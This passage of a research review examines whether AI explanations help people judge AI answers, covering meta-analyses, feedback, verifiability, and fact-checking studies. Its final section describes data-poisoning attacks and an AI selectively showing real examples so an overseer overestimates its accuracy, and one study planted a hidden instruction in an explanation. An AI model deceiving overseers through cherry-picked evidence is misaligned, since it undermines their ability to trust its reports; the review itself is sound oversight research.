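Results also depend on how good the AI is. In one early experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people shown the AI's answers and explanations 74.6%. When the AI is that much more accurate than its users, explanations can raise accuracy by making people accept more of its answers, even if people get no better at spotting its errors.

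Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this problem throughout the earlier experiments they reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would have done better alone. For their own experiments, the researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the average participant, so that accepting more of its answers would not by itself raise participants' accuracy.

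The 1,626 online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence level. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, and others also covered the runner-up answer.

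People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not add significantly to this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the extra right answers and the extra errors roughly cancelled out. The persuasive explanations in the example of 100 answers had the same effect.

These systems were much simpler than current ones. In a pilot, the AI added up a weight for each word in a review, and it could only highlight text, not present an argument. Experiments with language models have since tested whether better-written explanations help more.

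### What the averages show

Experiments measure performance in different units, so a meta-analysis, which combines their results, needs a common scale. The usual one is *Hedges' g*:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores being compared, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. J corrects for small samples and is just under 1 (about 0.98 for two groups of 20). If s is 10 points, a g of 0.3 is a difference of about 3 points.

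*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations therefore showed no *synergy* on average, which would mean doing better than both.

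When Cabrera and colleagues tested people on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI helped people, but they would have done better to copy all its answers. On a bird task in the same study, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Across the meta-analysis, synergy likewise averaged +0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

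Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to either comparison. Explanations may still have helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

The team updated its analysis for generative AI in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and read the studies, which supplied 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), though the second comparison used only 171 effect sizes.

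This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The analysis was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways. People may also have gained simply by accepting more answers from an AI that was better at the task than they were, without getting better at judging those answers.

### Learning the right answer afterwards

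An average can hide conditions under which explanations help. One may be *outcome feedback*, which means telling people the correct answer after each judgment. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included an experiment with such feedback. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 judgments, with no practice and no feedback.

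The table gives their estimates of synergy, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| Experiments with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people given explanations but no feedback would score about 3 points below the better of the person or the AI working alone. With feedback too, they would score about 3 points above it, but the interval for that estimate includes zero, so there may be no synergy. The evidence that feedback makes a difference when people have explanations is somewhat stronger, with an estimated difference of 6 points, or 0.60 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.94). Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

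Feedback could help people learn which explanations to trust. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time when its explanation cites a specific figure and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Someone who judges 15 answers of each kind and gets feedback will typically see one or two errors when the explanation cites a figure and seven or eight when it doesn't. Without feedback, they may not learn that any of the answers were wrong.

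The re-analysis cannot show that this is what happened. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have used easier tasks, weaker AI systems or more skilled people. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one other feature of the experiments, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This makes it less likely that any one of those features accounts for the result, but several together still could. The estimate for explanations with feedback also rests on only 24 effect sizes, from ten papers at most. The researchers call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

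A more recent experiment shows that feedback is not always enough. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave all 320 participants feedback after every judgment. Participants read a short profile and predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

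Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Feedback may have taught people little because a student's result depends on many things that a short profile leaves out. The explanations for right and wrong predictions could therefore look much the same, no matter how many examples people saw.

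Outcome feedback also requires someone to know the right answers. A developer can provide it in practice sessions on old cases, but usually not for the new cases the overseer must judge.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both the clearest example of confidence rising without accuracy and the largest gain in accuracy. The study began with visual puzzles in which people chose the missing panel of a three-by-three grid. Twenty-seven master's students answered each puzzle three times, first without help, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either a few lines written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the images had most influenced a different model.

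| | Before any help | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, and adding its explanation did not improve their accuracy further. Their confidence rose only when they also saw the explanation (p = 0.010).

But the rise in confidence was only a fifth of a point. Everyone saw an explanation at the third stage, so part of the rise could have come from a third look at the puzzle, though the second look did not raise confidence. With 27 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

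In a second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each attempted ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six of them, so a student who copied it every time would have scored 60%. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and those who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5%. Accuracy was 55.0% with heatmaps, 57.0% with written explanations and 60.5% with the AI's probability for each option.

When the AI was wrong, students who saw written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. However, the revised paper reports that the differences between forms of help were not statistically significant.

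The third experiment used LSAT questions instead of puzzles. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
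| Explanation written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Explanations from the language model raised students' accuracy by 24 points, to well above the AI's own 60%. Students accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than make them agree. This may be because readers can check a logical argument against the question itself.

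If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on the gain would be about 11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. But the test had only ten questions, and a different set might give a different result. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy as for the correction of errors, both in this experiment and in the second one, so some of those figures may be copying errors.

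Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on LSAT questions. Their comparison group could see the AI's confidence, but that probably doesn't account for the difference, because showing probabilities didn't improve accuracy on LSAT questions in the newer experiment. The language model's explanations may have been better than those in the earlier study. In the newer experiment, they did much better than explanations written by experts.

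The language model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points on LSAT logic questions but by only 3.5 points on puzzles. Students' ratings of their own understanding would not have revealed the size of this difference. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding at 4.40 with the LSAT explanations and 4.10 with the puzzle explanations.

The paper's first version emphasized a general "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident without reliably making them more accurate. The revision drops this framing and concludes that no form of help was consistently best. That conclusion fits the data better, because accuracy on one of the two tasks was highest with the most fluent explanations.

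### Clinicians and a biased AI

These experiments tested students and online workers, who may be easier to mislead than trained professionals. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in a 2023 randomized study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

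On their own, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points when it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer. The researchers then made some models systematically biased, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

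Some highlights marked features that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have helped expose the bias. The clinicians still mostly failed to recognise that the model was unreliable. Their medical training did not prevent this, at least with this kind of explanation and when each clinician saw only a few cases.

### Longer explanations

The effect of an explanation's length on confidence is clearer. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In the experiment that varied length, 179 people saw long explanations, short ones, or a single sentence that gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the single sentences were about nine.

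People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were correct. The researchers measured this ability with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single-sentence ones. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did.

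The models' internal probabilities carried more information about which answers were right than their wording did, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. In a simulation, the researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model gave a low probability. In those judgments, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

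This did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because few participants knew the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, the answer they chose instead was right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but that alone would not stop people from taking length as a sign of quality.

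### Confidence from an answer alone

An AI can raise people's confidence without any added explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong and let participants decline to answer.

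In the experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people without AI declined 17% of the questions and answered 28% correctly. People who could consult the AI declined 1% and answered 10% correctly, but their average confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6 for people without it. When people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, those with AI got 17% right, but their confidence hardly changed.

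None of the experiments compared answers with and without explanations, so they can't show what explanations add. The fall in accuracy also doesn't indicate how accurate people would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions the AI would fail on. The result does show that a group without AI is a poor baseline for judging explanations. If people given answers and explanations are more confident than people given neither, the answers alone might account for the difference.

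In the visual-puzzle experiment, by contrast, students did not become more confident when they saw the AI's answer. They had already committed to an answer, and the AI often contradicted it. People who start with little idea of the answer may gain confidence from any plausible suggestion.

### When confidence does not rise

Several results from 2026 suggest that explanations don't always make people more confident. In a fact-checking study in Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale in the three explanation conditions, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.652). Marusich and colleagues found that explanations led people to follow the AI more often, but found no evidence that they changed how closely people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

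Some explanations are also meant to make people more careful. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers report that the charts improved both task performance and fairness. But they had generated the charts from random numbers and balanced them across the recommendations, so a chart gave no real information about whether a particular recommendation was right. Performance may have improved because the charts prompted people to look harder at each case.

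Explanations can even make an overseer too sceptical, at least when the overseer is another AI. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and a set of reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of the steps the AI had supposedly taken to verify its choice. The models had the evidence they needed to catch every error.

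When reviews did not name the restaurant they described, adding a detailed account of the checking increased the share of correct recommendations that overseers rejected from 39% to 60%. They caught about 99% of errors without the account and all of them with it. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones changed little (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66), but they became less willing to accept recommendations. The researchers estimated that the detailed account would be worth having only if missing an error were about 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

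Naming the restaurant in each review greatly reduced wrongful rejections, though they still rose in three of the models as the accounts became more detailed. They barely changed in the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The experiment had no human overseers, so people might not react this way. But a developer who uses language models as overseers can't assume that explanations will affect the models the way they affect people.

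### Where the extra confidence comes from

Some of the confidence people gain from explanations may be reasonable. If an overseer has good grounds to trust an AI as a helpful teacher, a clear reason from the AI is evidence that its answer is right. But this doesn't explain why longer explanations make people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

One possible cause is *fluency*. When an explanation is well organised and easy to read, people may take that ease as a sign that the answer is correct. Another is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002, after experiments in which people rated their understanding of everyday devices, tried to explain how the devices worked, and then lowered their ratings. Overseers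 who have followed each sentence of an AI's reasoning might similarly feel able to judge the whole argument, and discover gaps in their understanding only when they try to reconstruct it.

Both accounts assume that people read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this. Its 283 online participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and decided again. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction.

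That test probably exaggerates how often people ignore explanations, because it used the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Still, an unread explanation could raise confidence if people assume that an AI that gives reasons must have good ones.

Existing experiments don't separate these causes. A longer explanation contains more fluent text, gives people more to feel they have understood, and looks more impressive even to those who skip it. Marusich and colleagues came closer by varying style while keeping length and reading level similar. People relied on the AI no more with the most persuasive style than with the neutral one, which suggests that forceful language adds little. But all the explanations were fluent, so the experiment couldn't isolate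 the effect of fluency.

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, proposes comparing explanations that are merely fluent with ones that show where the person's reasoning differs from the AI's. He predicts that fluent explanations will raise confidence more than calibration, while the other kind will improve calibration. The experiment would be useful to designers, but it wouldn't show whether fluent explanations had their effect through their style or by giving people a false sense of understanding. The table shows three changes to the experiment that could help separate these two causes.

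| Change to the experiment | If fluency is the cause | If the illusion of depth is the cause | If the explanation's presence is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same reasons in clumsy prose | Confidence falls | Confidence falls only if people feel they understand less | Confidence stays high |
| Ask people to reconstruct the reasoning from memory before judging | Confidence changes little | Confidence falls | Confidence changes little |
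| Put the explanation behind a button that few people press | Confidence falls | Confidence falls | Confidence stays high |

The second change is the best test of the illusion, provided that another group spends the same time rereading the explanation. Otherwise, a fall in confidence might come from the extra thinking time. The experiment also needs both right and wrong AI answers. If reconstructing the reasoning lowered confidence equally in both, overseers would reject more answers but be no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

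## Which explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easier to check, and that this is why explanations failed in most experiments and worked in a few. Its main example is a maze. An AI says that the maze has a way out, and the overseer must decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, the overseer can trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the overseer can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a way out.

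An AI's explanations can make people more accurate even when the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone could accept the AI's correct answers and classify the other 90% of images unaided. They would get 80% of those right, which is 72% of the total, raising their overall accuracy to 82%.

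The same kind of explanation can help people check an answer on one task but not on another. If an AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm, the overseer can confirm his birthplace. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Even when a highlight reveals what looks like a bad reason, such as the word "Chicago" in judging whether a hotel review is fake, the AI's answer may still be right, so overseers have to solve the problem themselves.

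Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's answers and confidence without explanations. This comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of checkable explanations, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed checking. They also classed written arguments about logic questions as uncheckable, but Cohen and colleagues later found large gains from such arguments.

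Some explanations let people confirm one answer but not its opposite. A valid path through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Likewise, an overseer can confirm a fault in a contract by reading the clause the AI points to, but no single clause can show that the rest of the contract is sound.

### What an explanation is worth

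Decision theory can put a number on an explanation's value. Suppose an overseer chooses an action a, such as accepting or rejecting an answer, and the payoff u(a, s) depends on the truth, s. The best average result the overseer can get from some information V is

R(V) = average over v of [max over a of E(u(a, s) | v)]

Here v is what the overseer happens to see. For each v, the overseer picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If the overseer already has the case X and the AI's answer Ŷ, the value of adding an explanation Z is

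value of Z = R(X, Ŷ, Z) − R(X, Ŷ)

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers about contracts, 60 of them right. An overseer who hasn't read the contracts does best by accepting every answer, which gives 60 correct verdicts. Now suppose the AI's explanations cite a specific clause for 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The overseer can accept the 60 answers with a citation and reject the 40 without, which gives 50 + 30 = 80 correct verdicts, 20 more than without the explanations.

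Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed only from the case and the AI's answer is of no use to a perfect reasoner who has seen both. Such a reasoner knows how cases, answers and explanations relate to the truth. Because the case and the answer determine the explanation, the reasoner could predict it before seeing it.

An explanation of this kind can therefore help people only because they are not perfect reasoners. Guo and colleagues suggest that it might save work for people who would struggle to extract the same information from the case, or prompt people to use knowledge they already have by letting them compare the AI's reasons with their own. Neither would help someone who knows nothing about the task, such as the alien who sees "basketball" highlighted.

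Chen and colleagues tested how people's own knowledge affects their agreement with an AI. They asked 242 online participants to predict from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. A mock AI gave a prediction and highlighted one of the two features. Participants who saw the features labelled only "A" and "B" agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real labels.

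Seventy of the people who saw the real labels believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more. When the AI predicted what they would expect, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time if it highlighted education and 83.6% if it highlighted age. But the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, and a mistaken belief about income would sway people just as much as a correct one.

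Guo and colleagues suggest testing whether an explanation could help before running a full experiment. Researchers would first record people's decisions without the explanation, then calculate how much better a perfect reasoner could do with those decisions and the explanation than with the decisions alone. For the reviews that Bansal and colleagues had used, the possible improvement was almost zero, which fits the finding that explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

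By this calculation, there was more to gain in the early experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI far outperformed its users. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points there, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random words can't reveal why the AI gave its answer, so most of the gain probably came from people accepting more of its answers.

Guo and colleagues also reject the claim that an explanation must let people check the answer. A notice that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case doesn't let them check it, but can lead them to use their own judgment, as Cabrera and colleagues' notes did for the two woodpeckers. The objection is fair, but such a notice helps only if the overseer can judge the case without the AI or pass it to someone who can. An explanation that lets people check the answer, such as a path through a maze, also helps those who couldn't have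 found the answer themselves.

An explanation can contain useful information that its reader doesn't use. Guo and colleagues simulated an audit in which one language model judged whether another had been trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of patterns inside the second model. Three descriptions contained nearly all the available information but raised the auditor's accuracy by only 2 points, while five descriptions raised it by 4 points.

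### When checking is worth the effort

People may skip a check for good reasons. Fok and Weld argue that reliance should be judged by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, not by how each case came out. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time is sensible to rely on an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in a case where the AI is wrong. The standard suits someone who just wants good answers, but it gives an overseer little reason to look for the AI's rare errors.

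In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

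The drawn paths made no clear difference to over-reliance in 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes. In 50 by 50 mazes, which take much longer to solve, they reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help at any size. They described the same path, but people had to trace it themselves, so checking took more work.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn a larger bonus for a correct one, which made checking more worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always leads to the right exit, checking gains a person 10 cents on average when a correct answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it earns 1 cent.

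In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw these paths accepted a wrong answer. Each person saw only about three of these paths, so the study could easily have missed a true acceptance rate of a few per cent. The design also has limited practical use, because software that can detect an illegal move could reject the answer itself, and people are needed most for errors that software can't detect.

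### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs. In the first, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

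The 199 online participants were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals, then choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how well participants did at picking the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with plain explanations | AI with one of the three designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
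| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with plain explanations and 67% with the designs. Some of the extra thinking apparently led people to reject good advice.

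The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing first works better than waiting. Popularity was a poor guide to effectiveness, since the more people trusted the AI and wanted to use the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

Committing first can also make people stick to a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in only 1.7% of cases. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other suggested the correct one, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. No teams saw the suggestions first, so the study can't show how much committing first contributed to this.

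Teams were also 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question, which they could check against what they had just heard.

### Evidence without a verdict

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations that report evidence with ones that draw conclusions. They gave 80 online workers claims to fact-check, along with either passages found by a search engine or a language model's written explanation. The workers relied too much on the model's explanations when those were wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that such explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

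Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test, on fact-checking. Sophie Bridgers, one of the lead researchers, explained the choice of task in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk she gave before the results were ready. She said they chose fact-checking because it is a real safety problem, people already find it hard, and the right answers are more objective than judgments of quality.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already labelled each one accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

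The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But the AI was less accurate when it was less confident. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

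The researchers next tested what kind of help to give people on the uncertain sentences. They compared an unaided group with nine groups that each received a different form of help, with about 72 people per group. The table shows the main results, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. "No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
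|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

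The fullest reports helped people most when the AI was right but made them less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Quotations also helped when the AI was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. They raised overall accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant gain.

The evidence for over-reliance on the fuller reports (p < 0.001) is stronger than for the benefit of quotations (p = 0.023). If none of the nine forms of help had any effect, the chance of at least one result as strong as the quotation result could be as high as one in five. The size of the gain from quotations is also slightly uncertain because, given how often the AI was right, the two unaided figures in the table should average about 67%, not the reported 69.3%.

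The results partly support the idea that people judge answers better when checking takes less work. Quotations selected from search results helped, probably because people had less to read, while the search results alone made no clear difference. The quotations also brought in facts from outside the sentence, so Guo and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to them. But the fuller reports required even less work and led people into more errors. People can simply accept a verdict shown on the screen, but when they see only quotations they have to reach a judgment themselves, much as they do when they commit to an answer first.

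The researchers then collected more ratings from people who were shown quotations and took majority votes. Using these votes for the uncertain sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3%, or about 70 fewer errors across the 1,918 sentences than the AI made alone. About 170 errors remained. Better explanations could not have caught roughly three-quarters of them, because they were on sentences where the AI was confident and the method used no human ratings.

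Factors other than the quotations may explain some of the improvement. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may have made accuracy look higher than it would be on new sentences. They also let people from earlier rounds take part again, so some raters had more practice than those in the original unaided group.

Practice made a large difference. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer produced a significant gain on the uncertain sentences (p = 0.647), and full reports with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were with no help (p = 0.004). Combining unaided votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy, only a point below the earlier result with quotations. A developer who tests an explanation only when overseers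 are new could keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

### Checks that cost too much or prove too little

Many of the tasks people now give to AI are harder to check than a path through a maze. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an AI that operates a computer. The display listed everything the AI had done, with summaries along the way, and people missed small errors that had large effects. A complete record may contain the evidence of a mistake, but people can have to read all of it to find that evidence.

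Software takes less effort to check with unit tests, short programs that confirm code behaves as expected. But *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that these tests scale poorly in real projects and may not suit the user's expertise, and that people still check AI-written code tediously, by hand. The paper proposes that the AI should choose what to show based on the task and the user, but leaves open how to tell whether that choice was good and how much people can read before their judgment suffers.

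An explanation can also pass a check and still lead to a wrong answer. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports a test on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The AI's explanations were programs, so anyone could run them to see whether they reproduced the examples. The AI found programs that did so for 106 puzzles but solved at most 68. For at least 38 puzzles, the explanation fitted every example but the answer was wrong, because the examples allowed more than one rule.

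No explanation can settle some questions at the time they're asked, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. An explanation might show that the AI used the wrong records, but even with correct records and sensible reasons, the outcome would still be uncertain. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow easy checking, whatever the explanation.

Even evidence that people can check may be one-sided. Suppose ten web pages discuss a claim, and seven contradict it. An AI that has wrongly concluded that the claim is true can quote the other three word for word. An overseer could confirm every quotation and still reach the wrong verdict. To find the other seven pages, the overseer would have to do the search that the quotations were meant to replace. Gor and colleagues found that quotations were one of the things that made people trust an AI's explanation, but they did not predict whether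 the AI was right.

The DeepMind raters had some protection against one-sided evidence. They could see the search results beside the selected quotations, and they were warned that the evidence might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. The researchers had also trained the AI to look for reputable evidence rather than to win the raters' agreement.

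## What happens when the teacher's interest differs from the learner's?

If the DeepMind researchers had rewarded their fact-checking AI for getting raters to agree with it, it might have learned to pick different quotations. Learning theory describes how a teacher with that goal would choose its lessons, and economists have shown how much people can still learn from an adviser who has a stake in their decision. In this section, an AI "wants" something if it chooses what to show as though that were its goal.

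### The same formula with a different target

In Zhu's formula, the teacher looks for a cheap lesson that brings the learner close to a target. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put an attacker's preferred belief in place of the truth and kept the rest:

minimise over D: R_A(θ̂) + E_A(D, D₀), subject to θ̂ = A(D)

D₀ is the learner's original data, and D is now the attacker's altered version. R_A measures how far the learner's conclusion, θ̂, is from the one the attacker wants, and E_A measures how much the attacker had to change. One example uses the number of days a Wisconsin lake was frozen each year during the twentieth century. That number fell by about a tenth of a day per year, and the attacker wants to hide the trend. The best attack changes every year's figure slightly under one measure of effort, and makes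 a large change to a single year under another. Mei and Zhu suggest that defenders could use such calculations to decide which data to inspect.

A teacher who selects examples can mislead a learner without altering any of them. Suppose an AI has been right on 60% of past questions, and an overseer will estimate its accuracy from the share of right answers in a sample of ten. A teacher who wants the estimate to be accurate would show six right answers and four wrong ones, while one who wants the overseer to believe 90% would show nine right and one wrong. All the examples are real in both cases, and a random sample of ten would include nine or more right answers about one time in twenty.

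A learner who only eliminates hypotheses would, at worst, remain undecided after seeing such a selection. The overseer in this example mistakenly treats the selection as a random sample. An overseer who knew why the AI had chosen these ten answers would not assume that the proportion among them holds for the AI's answers in general.

### Claims that nobody can check

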